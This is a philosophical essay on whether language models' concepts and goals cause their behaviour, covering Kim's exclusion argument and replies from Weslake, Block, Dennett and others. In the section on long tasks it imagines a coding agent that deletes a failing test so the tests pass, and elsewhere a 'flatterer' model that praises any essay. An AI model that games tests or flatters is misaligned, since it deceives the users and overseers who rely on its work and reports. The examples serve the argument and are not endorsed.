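Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein review the main theories in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and argue that language models satisfy key conditions from each. One of their examples is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to give high probabilities to legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

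A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to stand for a different board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The researchers had left a quarter of the possible openings out of training, and the model did equally well on games that began with them. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model represents the board, though they mention later work suggesting that it picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules.

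The editing experiment shows that the activations affect the moves. It doesn't explain why they are about a black *square*, and the theories give different answers:

| What content depends on | Why a pattern is about a black square | Facts needed besides the current activations |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The pattern makes it likely that the square is black. | When the pattern occurs with other inputs |
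| Structure | The pattern's relations to other patterns match the relations between squares. | The patterns for other inputs |
| Selection | Training kept the pattern because it kept track of black squares. | The training history |
| Causal connection | Black squares, or records of them, led to the pattern. | Events in the outside world |
| Interpretation | Attributing a belief about the square best explains what the model does. | Behavior with other inputs |

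A photograph of an identical twin shows why outside events might matter. It is a picture of only one twin, even though it looks exactly like both. Likewise, two models could have the same activations for the name "Jordan Lee" but be thinking of different people, if they think at all.

A model can also hold a belief that it is not using. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the weights store these standing representations, while the activations hold the ones in use. On this view, a model would still believe that Paris is in France when processing a question about cats.

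### The same activations with a different meaning

In Kim's diagram, the brain state P causes the next brain state and also determines the mental state M. Weslake calls physicalists who accept this *internalists*. *Externalists* think the physical state sufficient for the effect does not determine the mental state by itself. He points out that nearly everyone in the interventionist debate has assumed internalism, although most nonreductive physicalists hold theories of the mind that imply externalism.

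Retraining only the toy network's early weights, as discussed earlier, can illustrate the externalist case. Suppose harmful requests normally produce the pattern (2, 1) and requests for cake recipes produce (0, 0), with *d* on in both cases. A mirrored network differs only in its early weights, which swap the two patterns. Assume that a pattern represents whatever kind of request normally produces it.

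| Pattern | Early weights | What the pattern represents | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Original | A harmful request | 1 |
| (2, 1) | Mirrored | A cake recipe | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Original | A cake recipe | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Mirrored | A harmful request | 0 |

Let P₁ be the activations and the later weights, and let P₂ be whatever else the content depends on, which here is the early weights. Weslake's argument then runs as follows:

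1. P₁ is sufficient for the output.
2. P₁ and P₂ together determine the content, but neither determines it alone.
3. Someone can therefore change the content by changing P₂ while P₁ stays the same.
4. This change leaves the output as it was.
5. Once P₁ is in place, the content makes no difference to the output.

In the table, when the mirrored early weights replace the original ones and the pattern stays at (2, 1), the content changes from "harmful" to "cake recipe", but *y* remains 1.

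Weslake's defense of C does not work for content, because it relied on C and the pattern never appearing in the same causal model. The pattern and its content can each be present or absent, in any combination, so they can appear in the same causal model, and there the content has no effect.

Weslake replies with another causal model, which contains P₂, the content and the output, but not P₁. If the early weights keep their original values, changing the content from "harmful" to "cake recipe" requires changing the pattern from (2, 1) to (0, 0). The output then falls from 1 to 0, so the content is a cause in this causal model. By Weslake's standard, one such causal model is enough for the content to count as a cause.

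But the content's effect depends on the early weights. In the mirrored network, the same change in content raises the output from 0 to 1. So the explanation "It refused because it took the request to be harmful" can be true of the original network but not of the mirrored one.

### Pocket calculators

Weslake thinks that this reply exposes a weakness in interventionism. He uses the example of a pocket calculator, which the philosopher Michael Rescorla discusses. What the calculator's states mean depends on its physical state and on how people interpret it. If everyone agreed that each digit stood for the next number up, the calculator would still display the same digits. But if the interpretation stays the same, changing what the states mean requires changing the physical state, which can change the display.

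These are the same two results as for the network, so the one-model standard implies that meanings cause the calculator's display. Rescorla and Weslake both think meanings do not cause it.

Requiring a cause to make a difference in both causal models does not solve this, because it would mean that the presence of air is not a cause of a match's lighting, since the lighting depends only on the oxygen. A cause and a non-cause can therefore both make a difference in one model but not the other. Weslake concludes that interventionists still have to explain what distinguishes the two cases and show that minds are causes. Kim had asked for much the same thing in 1998 from opponents who relied on counterfactuals.

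Weslake's own rule that a causal model must allow every combination of its variables' values permits the calculator model, which interventionists would like to exclude. Any physical state could have any meaning under a suitable interpretation, so every combination is possible. Strictly applied, the rule does exclude a causal model that contains both air and oxygen, because there is no air without oxygen.

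People interpret a chatbot's words as they interpret a calculator's digits, and their interpretation does not affect which token comes next. If a chatbot's goals existed only in readers' interpretations, they would be no more causal than the meanings of the digits. Anyone who claims that the goals cause its behavior has to appeal to something the network has regardless of how people interpret it, such as internal states or a training history.

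### One step and a long task

Suppose two versions of a language model both praise a good essay. One version, the flatterer, would praise any essay, while the other, the critic, praises only good ones. On this essay, they have the same activations at some complete layer and the same weights after it, so they assign the same probabilities to the next token. "It praised the essay because it wanted to please" may be true of the flatterer and false of the critic, but swapping one for the other would not change those probabilities.

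Weslake's reply helps only if the goal depends partly on the current activations. The goal does depend on them if the flatterer has an active direction for pleasing the user, which a researcher could remove to see whether the praise becomes less likely. But if wanting to please consists entirely in how the model would respond to other essays, then changing the activations at this step cannot change the goal, and the goal does not cause this token even by Weslake's lenient standard.

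In a long task, however, the model's responses to other inputs start to matter. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, language models that use tools such as code editors and file systems to carry out tasks in many steps. These agents break an objective into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. They often write out a plan as a list and then follow it.

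Suppose one agent wants the software to work, and another only wants the tests to pass. They behave identically for 39 steps. At step 40 a test fails, and the bug is hard to fix. The first agent repairs the code, while the second deletes the test. The difference between their goals has no effect on the first 39 steps, but it affects the finished software.

In Weslake's terms, part of P₂ has become part of P₁. At step 1, the weights that determine how an agent responds to a failed test may have no effect on the output. Over the whole task, they are part of the sufficient cause of the outcome, together with the other weights, the random draws and the tool results.

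Small differences can also accumulate over many steps. If two agents' goals lead them to act differently at one step in a hundred, and the steps are independent, the chance that they act the same way at all 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

As the task gets longer, more of the goal's basis is among the sufficient causes, and the goal becomes more like C. The original exclusion argument still applies to the goal, but so does Weslake's answer, which is to put the goal and its realizer in separate causal models. Even in a long task, some facts are not among the sufficient causes. If no test ever fails, differences in how the agents would respond to failure make no difference, and neither does anything in their training histories that left no trace in the weights.

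Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution about the goals of such agents:

- Users set the agent's goal in the prompt, so the goal is not one that the agent produced itself.
- The agents they describe start each session without memories of earlier ones, so they have no lasting set of beliefs.
- Training, system prompts and users all shape an agent's behavior, and the result may be a patchwork of competing tendencies without a single goal.

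These are reasons to doubt that the agent has goals in the full sense. But a goal that comes from the prompt is easier to test as a cause, because a researcher can delete the instruction, run the task again and see which steps change.

### Goals that people define by behavior

Ned Block raised a different worry in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990). If we define a state by the behavior it produces, the state seems unable to cause that behavior. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Having this virtue just means having some property that makes people sleep. The drug's chemistry, not the virtue, causes the sleep.

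Functional definitions of mental states face the same danger, as we saw with a concept of harm defined as whatever leads to a refusal. But Kim's definitions also include a state's typical causes, so they imply something about which requests lead to refusals. A state can also have effects that are not part of its definition. If the concept of harm also makes the model warn the user, for example, Block's worry does not arise for the warning.

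Goals are more exposed to this worry if we attribute them only because they predict behavior. On a view called interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its sufficiently complex behavior. The system's internal states don't directly matter.

If we define a goal as a pattern in a model's behavior, the goal cannot cause the behavior that makes up the pattern. Suppose we define the goal of pleasing users as praising at least three out of four weak essays, and a model has this goal because it praises essays 1, 2 and 3 but not essay 4. We can remove the goal by making the model stop praising any one of the three essays. If we choose essay 2 or 3, the model still praises essay 1. If we choose essay 1, its praise disappears only because we removed it directly, so this doesn't show that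 the goal caused it.

Prediction makes this less trivial. We might attribute the goal of winning to a chess program from its first twenty moves, then use that goal to predict the next one. Our definition didn't include that move, so the prediction could have been wrong. But a successful prediction does not make the goal a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, the weights could cause all twenty-one moves without the pattern in the first twenty causing anything.

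So Block's worry applies to goals that consist only of patterns in behavior, but not in the same way to a goal whose whole pattern is produced by a single internal state. If removing one direction from the model's activations stopped it from praising all three essays, we could identify the goal with that state, and the explanation would no longer be empty. Interpretationists would still say the model could have the goal without any such state, but they would then need a different account of how the goal causes anything.

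Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behavior a great deal, and then there may be no stable pattern to call a goal. They offer two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tell different users different things to achieve it. The second answer needs independent evidence, because a goal vague enough to fit every output does not explain any of them.

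### Does a computation ignore what its symbols mean?

According to the classical computational theory of mind, thinking is a kind of computation on symbols. Many philosophers think this computation responds only to the form of the symbols, as a calculator does, and worry that the symbols' meanings therefore have no effects. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2012), Rescorla builds on Block's discussion to state a particularly troubling version of this worry, and answers it with an interventionist theory. As part of his answer, he denies that digital computation is the formal manipulation of symbols.

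A neural network's formulas contain only numbers, but that doesn't by itself rule out his approach. No formula in the toy network refers to harm, but none refers to C either, and earlier we found good reasons to count C as a cause. We still need to explain how a state's meaning can matter when it depends on things other than the current activations.

*From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) allows that computation may be insensitive to content but denies that this makes content causally irrelevant. It argues from the fact that one physical state can realize several formal systems. Suppose an electronic component gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If a high voltage means 1 and a low voltage means 0, the component computes "and". If the meanings are swapped, it computes "or", because it then gives 1 whenever at least one input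 is 1.

The content of the states might help determine which of the two functions the component computes. This could explain how content matters to the computation, but the voltages are the same on either interpretation. An exclusionist could therefore accept the point and still deny that content affects the voltages. The article leaves open exactly how higher-level causation relates to physical causation.

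Another strategy is to choose a theory on which content depends more on the system itself. *How Does Mind Matter?* proposes reviving an unpopular theory based on resemblance, and concludes that we seem to need it to explain why content matters. There is some evidence that language models have the kind of structure this theory requires. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, examples that matched the names of shades of red with numerical color codes. The model could then match the names of shades of blue with their codes, which suggests that its representations of colors are related to one another much as the colors are.

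These relations depend on the weights and can affect what the model does. However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that different sets of things can have the same structure, so structure alone does not determine which things a representation is about. If we also appeal to a causal connection to the world to determine this, part of the content again depends on facts outside the network.

### What triggers an output and what set the network up

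Weslake's argument keeps the later weights the same while the content changes. But those weights also have causes, and content may be among them. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) distinguishes a *triggering cause*, an event or condition that comes before an effect and is regularly followed by it, from a *structuring cause*, which makes a triggering cause produce the effect that it does. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement triggers the cursor's motion, but the hardware and programming are the reason that moving the mouse has this effect.

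When a chatbot refuses a request, the request triggers the activations that lead to the refusal. Training is the structuring cause because it set the weights that turn those activations into a refusal. The content of a goal or belief can be relevant to training even if it has no additional effect at the moment of the refusal.

Suppose training rewards the toy network for refusing harmful requests and answering questions about cakes, and can change only the later weights. The formula y = ReLU(t + d − 1) already produces this behavior in the original network. It produces the opposite behavior in the mirrored network, so training has to change the formula there, for example to y = ReLU(d − t). When *d* is on, the new formula outputs 1 if *t* is 0 and 0 if *t* is 1.

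| Network | Later weights | y for a harmful request | y for a cake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1 | 0 |
| Mirrored | Original | 0 | 1 |
| Mirrored | Retrained | 1 | 0 |

The pattern (2, 1) leads to a refusal in the original network and to an answer in the retrained one, because it represents harmful requests in the first and cake recipes in the second, and training adjusted the later weights accordingly. So if we let training adjust the later weights to the content instead of holding them fixed, the content does make a difference to what the activations do.

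Goldstein and Levinstein make a related comparison between training and natural selection. Selection keeps traits that help an organism survive and reproduce, while training keeps weights that reduce the network's error. Mutations are random, unlike the changes to weights, but they argue that this difference doesn't matter because both processes give a clear sense of what a state is for.

Using structuring causes to defend beliefs and goals raises two difficulties. The first is that many critics thought Dretske had explained the wrong thing. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports their complaint that he explains why a *type* of mental state causes one type of movement and not another, but not how content contributes to each particular movement. Similarly, training explains why the harm pattern leads to refusals in general, but a person who asks why the chatbot refused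 *this* request may want to know whether the pattern's meaning had anything to do with it. The article argues that Dretske's theory can be extended to answer the complaint.

The second difficulty is identifying which content did the structuring. Training changes the weights according to a score, so the network responds to whatever raised the score. If the harmful requests in the training data were also rude, as in the earlier example, rudeness may have produced the later weights. Researchers could investigate this by training networks on data that separates harmfulness from rudeness.

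Structuring causes also do not clearly separate chatbots from calculators. A calculator's designers wired it as they did because of what its digits would mean. One could answer that the designers' intentions shaped the calculator, whereas a mind's beliefs acquire their causal role through the mind's own learning. Language models are somewhere in between, because their weights change in response to the models' own errors, but people choose the data and the scoring.

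### Do AI systems control their actions?

List argues that some AI systems could have free will in a practical sense. His conditions are that the system acts on beliefs and desires, that it has alternatives to choose from, and that its beliefs, desires or intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does. He calls the last condition *causal control*. It holds when explanations that cite goals or representations are sometimes more accurate, informative or economical than low-level ones.

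To apply List's test, we ask what the system would have done without the goal, and the answer depends on how it loses the goal. If a user set the goal in the prompt, the obvious way to remove it is to delete the instruction, which changes the activations and probably the actions. If the system instead had a different training history but the same weights, its actions would stay the same. List's test therefore favors goals as causes when the relevant alternatives are different prompts or internal states, but not when they are different training histories.

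List does not think that every system with an apparent goal has free will. We can describe a simple chess program as choosing the best move, but we can describe it just as well as a rule that assigns one next position to each position on the board. Ascribing free will to it would be an over-interpretation, as it would be for a thermostat. List thinks we need the language of choice when a system is so complex that explaining it without that language is practically infeasible.

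That criterion seems to make a system's free will depend on the abilities of the people who explain it. If researchers invented a tool that made a language model's weights easy to understand, the model could lose its free will without changing. List partly answers this by allowing a realist version of his view, on which the usefulness of an explanation is only evidence of agency, much as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. But then usefulness no longer settles whether a goal is a cause, and the exclusion argument applies to the real goal that the evidence points to.

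Some critics object that AI systems act only when a person prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a time. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. He thinks the capacity for initiative comes in degrees and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. This fits the case of the coding agents, where a goal made more difference over the whole task than at any early step.

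*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes List for confusing "functional autonomy" with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. It argues that if a system has free will whenever ascribing it is useful for explanation, companies could avoid blame for harm by pointing to their systems' agency. The article proposes a stricter condition, that a system with robust free will must be able to revise its ultimate ends in light of what it values. It holds that this ability presupposes consciousness and attitudes such as resentment, and that no current AI system has this ability.

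The worry about companies is serious, but List does not claim that free will is enough for moral responsibility. He says responsibility also requires the capacity to think morally, which he doubts animals have even if they have free will. The stricter condition also has little bearing on causal control, since a system that cannot revise its ultimate ends might still act because of the ends it has. Meeting the condition would not satisfy an exclusionist either, because the ability to revise one's ends would have its own realizers.

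## Does the argument bite harder for a fully specified network than for a brain?

Kim wrote about brains, where we can't record everything that happens, but anyone with a copy of a language model can record every activation. The exclusion argument may therefore seem stronger for networks. However, the same access gives people who defend explanations in terms of concepts evidence that they don't have for brains.

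### What complete access adds

For brains, the evidence for completeness is only general. No one has written down a person's whole brain state and calculated what the person did next. The program that predicted monkeys' reaches from recorded neurons was wrong about a third of the time, probably because the electrodes missed many relevant neurons. A dualist could still attribute some of the errors to the mind.

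A forward pass leaves no such errors to explain. A researcher can save the activations at a complete layer, rerun the later layers and get the same probabilities every time, apart from rounding differences. Geiger and colleagues ask how the sciences of the mind would look if researchers could record any neural activity in unlimited detail and change it precisely. They point out that researchers often have this kind of access to artificial systems, limited only by how much computation their tools need.

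This access removes one defense of everyday psychology, that we have no better way to explain behavior. For a network, we already have the low-level calculation, so an exclusionist can say we don't need the concept of harm even as a placeholder.

Whether people still need the concept to *understand* the network is a separate question. Geiger and colleagues cite many authors, including Putnam, Fodor and the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that even with unlimited access to brains, we would be far from understanding thought. Similarly, someone could predict a refusal from a list of a billion multiplications without learning what the refused requests had in common.

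### Why certainty may not matter

Kim's premise requires only that a sufficient physical cause exists, not that anyone has found it. Neurons were sufficient for movements before scientists began to record them. Physicalists already accept this premise for brains, so proving its counterpart for networks changes little for them.

Certainty about completeness makes a large difference only to people who doubted it in the first place, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a physicalist is 95 percent confident that completeness is true of brains, 80 percent confident that mental states are distinct from brain states, and 50 percent confident in the exclusion principle. If the three claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38 percent. For a network, completeness is certain, so the probability rises to 40 percent. A dualist who gave completeness only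 30 percent for brains, but had the same confidence in the other two claims, would go from 12 percent to 40 percent.

Physicalists who reject Kim's argument mostly dispute the other two premises, and a copy of the weights supports neither. If anything, access to the weights could weaken the claim that the concept is distinct from the activations, because a researcher might find a simple condition on the activations, like a + b ≥ 2, and conclude that the concept is just that condition.

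If the argument applies to networks, it also applies to people. If a chatbot's concept of harm has no effects because its activations are sufficient to cause its behavior, then a person's belief that a request is harmful has no effects either, because the person's neurons are sufficient. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar choice to critics who call mental explanations of language models superfluous. They can either accept that their reasoning also removes human mental states or explain why explanations at two levels compete in a model but not in a person. In a footnote, the paper accepts that causal closure is a good reason to think they compete in a person too, unless actions have more than one sufficient cause. It adds that many philosophers would rather accept multiple sufficient causes than deny that wishes cause actions.

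Kim's own answer to the exclusion argument, functional reduction, may even work better for networks than for brains. Block (2003) says in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* that Kim applies this method to thought but not to pain, which leaves pain distinct from its physical basis and without effects. If a chatbot's concept of harm involves no feeling, defining it by its typical causes and effects may capture everything about it. The argument would then be easier to answer for the chatbot's concepts than for a person's pains.

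### Numbers on a chip

So far the activations have counted as the low level, but a chip stores these numbers as electrical charges. The number format determines which charges represent which numbers. Engineers often run the same weights in a shorter format to save memory. The table shows how three common formats store the toy pattern (2, 1) as bits.

| Format | *a* = 2 | *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 00000010 | 00000001 |
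| 16-bit floating point | 01000000 00000000 | 00111100 00000000 |
| 32-bit floating point | 01000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 | 00111111 10000000 00000000 00000000 |

The bits alone do not determine the number either. The 16 bits that represent 2 in the second row represent 16,384 if a program reads them as an ordinary integer.

Each bit also has many realizers. In a typical memory chip, a cell holds one value if its charge is above a threshold and the other if it is below, so many different numbers of electrons can store the same value. The condition "the charge is above the threshold" groups electrical states in the same way that a + b ≥ 2 groups activation patterns.

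The exclusion argument therefore applies one level further down. The fact that *a* is 2 is distinct from any particular arrangement of charges, since other arrangements could realize it. The charges and circuits are sufficient for the text on the screen. By the exclusion principle, neither the activations nor the weights cause that text.

An exclusionist could accept that the activations are excluded as causes too, but then "the activations caused the refusal, not the concept" is false, and the concept has no weaker claim to be a cause than the arithmetic does. Alternatively, the exclusionist could apply the principle only to levels within the program. The principle itself doesn't support this limit, so the exclusionist would need a reason for it other than wanting to keep the activations as causes.

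The chip also weakens the case that networks are special. We can prove that the arithmetic completely describes a mathematical function, but it is a high-level description of the chip, which follows that function only while it works properly. A description that covered memory faults would have to include the charges in memory and whatever might disturb them, and nobody can record and replay all of that for a chip or a brain.

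Neurons are high-level too, so brains face the same regress. Block notes that if Cain and Abel had spent ten years eating food made of different molecules of the same types, their bodies would have consisted mainly of different molecules, but Cain would still have strangled Abel. Changing a network's physical realizer is routine. A company can copy the weights to another kind of chip and expect nearly the same answers.

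### Causal drainage

Block uses this regress to argue against the exclusion principle itself. His argument, which philosophers call the drainage argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a sufficient cause at one level excludes a sufficient cause at any other.
2. Mental properties supervene on neurological ones, neurological properties on biochemical ones, and so on down through atoms to elementary particles.
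3. Each level then loses its causal powers to the one below it.
4. If there is no lowest level, nothing causes anything.
5. Whether there is a lowest level is an open question in physics.
6. Whether anything causes anything is not an open question.
7. The exclusion principle is therefore false.

For step 5, Block cites the physicist Hans Dehmelt, who suggested that particles might contain smaller particles without end. The Standard Model of particle physics has a lowest level, but Block reports that many physicists did not expect it to be the final theory.

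Block illustrates step 6 with a lawyer for tobacco and asbestos companies. The lawyer argues that physicists do not know whether matter has a lowest level, so it is an open question whether cancer ever causes death, and the companies therefore owe nothing. Everyone should reject this defense, and Block thinks the exclusion principle makes it possible.

An objector could equally argue that if the world began five seconds ago with false evidence of a long past, cancer never causes death. Block answers that this is only a skeptic's possibility, not an open scientific question. It would also destroy our evidence that cancer causes death, whereas endlessly divisible matter would not. Before the atomic theory, educated people are said to have believed that matter was infinitely divisible, and they could still find out what caused what.

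The step from "each level loses its powers to the next" to "nothing causes anything" is less secure, because it involves reasoning about an infinite series. Block admits he has not proved it, but replies that the lawyer's defense would then depend on two open questions, one in physics and one in logic, and that this would not improve the defense.

An exclusionist can also assume that there is a lowest level. This avoids the conclusion that nothing causes anything, but leaves particle physics as the only science that studies real causes. Even this milder result is awkward for networks, because we already know that there are charges and atoms beneath the activations, so the activations would not be real causes either.

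### Kim's attempts to stop the drain

Kim had considered the problem in his 1998 book and offered two answers, which Block quotes and criticizes.

One answer depends on what counts as a level. Socrates' goodness supervenes on his honesty, generosity, courage and wisdom, and all of these are properties of the same man. Kim concludes that supervenient properties and their bases belong to the same level, so causal powers do not drain from large things, such as people, into small things, such as cells.

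Block replies that causal powers could still drain from Socrates' mental properties into his atomic ones, even though both are properties of Socrates. The toy network supports this reply, because the exclusion argument applied to C although C and the pattern (2, 1) are properties of the same pair of units. Kim acknowledged that the exclusion problem remains within a level.

His other answer uses *micro-based* properties. A thing has such a property if it consists of certain parts, each with certain properties, arranged in a certain way. Being water, for example, is being composed of H₂O molecules. Since the micro-based property is identical to the arrangement, its causal power doesn't drain down to the arrangement.

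Block's objection is that identity requires a single composition, and many properties have several. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but both are rigid, and while they stay rigid they obey the same law of conservation of angular momentum. Temperature also seems to be realized differently in solids, gases, plasmas and a vacuum.

Kim usually responds to multiple realization by splitting the property into a separate one for each kind of realizer, as he did with pain and jade. Block thinks Kim needs a reason to split a property that already appears in a causal law. Diamond and glass break in different ways, but this does not show that rigidity has no effects while they are whole.

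Block also imagines a brain that is the mirror image of a normal one, down to its molecules. Its neurons would obey the same laws, although a melatonin pill would affect it differently. Similarly, two chips that run the same weights may do the same arithmetic when working normally but fail differently when they overheat.

To stop causal drainage at the activations, Kim would have to identify "*a* is 2" with one arrangement of charges. The property would then split into a separate one for each number format and type of chip, and "the activations caused the refusal" would refer to different causes on different servers. If we instead keep "*a* is 2" as one property despite its many realizers, we have no obvious reason not to treat C the same way.

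### Does exclusion spread to every science?

Block's argument assumes that the exclusion argument generalizes to all the sciences above physics. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, reports that most of the debate has been about whether this result is absurd and whether Kim can block it. Campbell instead questions the first half of Kim's argument, which claims that M can cause M\* only by causing P\*.

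Kim supported this with Edwards's dictum, named after the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who held that God creates the whole world anew at every instant. If so, the world a moment ago plays no part in producing the world now. Kim gives the example of a lump of bronze, whose current microstructure is enough to make it yellow now, whatever happened earlier. Its earlier color therefore seems irrelevant.

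Campbell replies that God's creation and the earlier state of the world would be two competing causes. The microstructure doesn't cause the yellow color in this sense, because the color supervenes on it. Two sufficient causes may compete, but it isn't clear why a cause should compete with a supervenience base. Kim wrote that he relied on readers to see the tension and that no principle would persuade those who did not.

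If Campbell is right, a concept at one layer of a network could cause a concept at a later layer without competing with the activations that realize the later concept. This would not help much with the network's output, because the scores for the next token are low-level quantities, and a concept that changes them competes with the activations. Campbell similarly concedes that the strategy is not available to nonreductive physicalists about the mind, who already hold that mental states have physical effects.

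### Running the same network twice

Full access to a network makes completeness certain, and it also lets researchers test difference-making directly, by running the network again with a single change. Millière and Buckner list several powerful tools that neuroscientists have, including drugs that target particular receptors, stimulation that activates or inhibits a brain area, and optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons. But neuroscientists can't return a brain to an earlier state to repeat a run this way.

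This matters for claims about a particular occasion. Suppose 60 of 100 people agree to do a stranger a favor. In a similar group of 100 who first learn that the stranger has a criminal record, 40 agree. The belief seems to have changed some answers, but we cannot tell whose. It may have led 20 people to refuse and had no effect on the other 80. The totals would be the same if it had reversed everyone's answer, since the 60 who would have agreed would refuse and the 40 who would have refused would agree. The share of people whose answer depended on the belief could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent.

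A researcher can run 100 prompts through a language model twice, using the same random numbers, and remove the direction for harm on the second run only. They can then compare each pair of replies to see which ones changed. Both runs start from the same network in the same state, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups being similar.

If causes are difference-makers, we could have better evidence for the effects of a chatbot's concept than for the effects of any single human belief, but this evidence would not persuade an exclusionist.

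### Virtual machines

Computer engineers have long worked with high-level states on machines whose physics they take to be complete. A *virtual machine*, such as an operating system or a text editor, is a machine that exists as a program running on another machine. Sloman (1998) argues in *Supervenience and Implementation* that virtual machines have causal powers even when the physical machine beneath them is causally complete. Engineers understand how this works, since they know how to build virtual machines, and Sloman proposes to extend what they know to minds and brains.

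For example, if cell B1 of a spreadsheet contains the formula "twice A1", changing A1 from 2 to 5 changes B1 from 4 to 10. We naturally say that the change in A1 caused the change in B1, though electrical charges in the chip were sufficient for everything on the screen.

When a spreadsheet updates in a hundredth of a second, we don't count that time once for the spreadsheet and again for the chip. Block makes a related point about the picture of causal work behind the exclusion principle. A cause that is sufficient at its own level does not use up part of a fixed total, so there is nothing to add up across levels.

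Scheutz (2014), in *Virtual Machines*, treats the mind-body problem as one case of the question of how a virtual machine can run on other machines, virtual or physical. On this view, a neural network is also a virtual machine. Its activations exist only because a program interprets the contents of a chip's memory as numbers and multiplies them. Someone who says the activations caused a refusal has therefore already accepted that a virtual machine's states can be causes.

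Sloman's comparison is persuasive about ordinary practice, but it does not refute exclusion. An exclusionist can say that engineers speak loosely when they say A1 changed B1, as people do when they say the sun rises. The comparison is also limited because the spreadsheet's programmers decided which part of memory would hold A1, while nobody decided which activations would hold the concept of harm. A researcher has to discover whether the network has such a state at all.

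### Two black boxes

*Two Black Boxes*, a fable by Daniel Dennett (1992), is about scientists who have full access to a mechanism and still miss something. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and is connected by a wire to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. In billions of trials, pressing *a* always makes the red light flash and pressing *b* always makes the green light flash.

The scientists find that each press sends a long string of pulses down the wire, and that the strings differ from press to press. They open the boxes and find computers. For any string, they can trace every step from the wire to the light, but they cannot work out what all the strings from button *a* have in common. The boxes' makers then explain that box A holds a large store of information about the world. Button *a* makes it send a statement that is true according to this store, and button *b* makes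 it send a false one. Box B checks each statement against its own store and lights red for true and green for false.

A much smaller version shows what the scientists were missing. In it, button *a* sends three digits in which the first two add up to the third, such as 2, 3, 5, and button *b* sends three digits that don't, such as 2, 3, 6. Of the 1,000 possible strings, 55 are correct sums. One version of box B adds the first two digits and compares the result with the third. Another looks the string up in a stored list of the 55 correct sums. The two versions take different steps but light red for the same strings.

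A complete trace of 2, 3, 5 explains why the red light came on that time. A thousand traces would let someone predict the light for every string. But button *a* always produces red because it sends only correct sums and box B checks them, and no trace includes that fact. The same fact also lets someone make a prediction about a third version that nobody has opened, provided that version checks sums too.

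The same could happen with a language model. Traces of its refusals in English, in French and in verse might share no obvious numerical feature, even though the model refused each time because the request was harmful. The low-level account would predict every refusal but leave out the pattern that connects them.

The list of 55 strings is itself a low-level description, and it captures the regularity perfectly for one box. But a reader who does not recognize the entries as sums has no reason to expect the next box to treat them the same way. An exclusionist can accept this and still say that, on each press, the pulses and circuits caused the light, and that knowing whether the statement is true only lets us pick out which strings do so. The fable is therefore strong evidence that a high-level explanation can add something to complete low-level knowledge. But it shows that truth is a *cause*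 only to someone who already thinks that causes are whatever supports such regularities.

### "It only multiplies matrices"

People who doubt that language models have minds often say that a model "only multiplies matrices" or "only predicts the next token". A matrix is a grid of numbers, here the weights between two layers. The first slogan is false if taken literally, because a network also applies nonlinear functions such as ReLU between the multiplications. Without them, a single multiplication could replace all the layers.

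People usually use these slogans to mean that the model has no concepts, beliefs or goals. The exclusion argument sounds similar, but its claim is that the model has them and they have no effects. Researchers also make a more limited claim, that a network holds certain information but doesn't use it. The table compares the three claims, using a concept of harm as the example.

| Claim | Is the concept or information there? | Does it affect the output? | Can experiments on the model count against the claim? |
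|---|---|---|---|
| "It only multiplies matrices", so it has no concepts | No | There is nothing to have an effect | Yes |
| The model holds information about harm but does not use it | Yes, the information | No, in this model | Yes |
| The exclusion argument is sound | Yes | No, in any model or person | No |

Grzankowski and colleagues examine the slogans as attempts to make mental explanations superfluous. They hold that such an attempt succeeds only if the low-level explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting it requires rejecting the other, and is also the better explanation. They use "exclusion" for a different argument, that a model's history rules out a mental state altogether.

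The slogan about tokens has trouble meeting the first condition. Predicting the word that follows "Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, and predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic. The training goal doesn't determine whether a model trained to predict text has learned to reason.

On the second condition, defenders of the slogans can say that their explanation is simpler because it leaves out mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "It multiplied matrices" fits any output, so it predicts none in particular. If we say instead that a model can track other people's beliefs, we can predict that it will pass new tests of that ability, and those tests may prove us wrong.

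Their replies do not show that models have mental states, and they allow that some debunking arguments may succeed. A model trained on many human descriptions of experience would produce such descriptions whether or not it had experiences, so its training is a real alternative to consciousness as an explanation for them.

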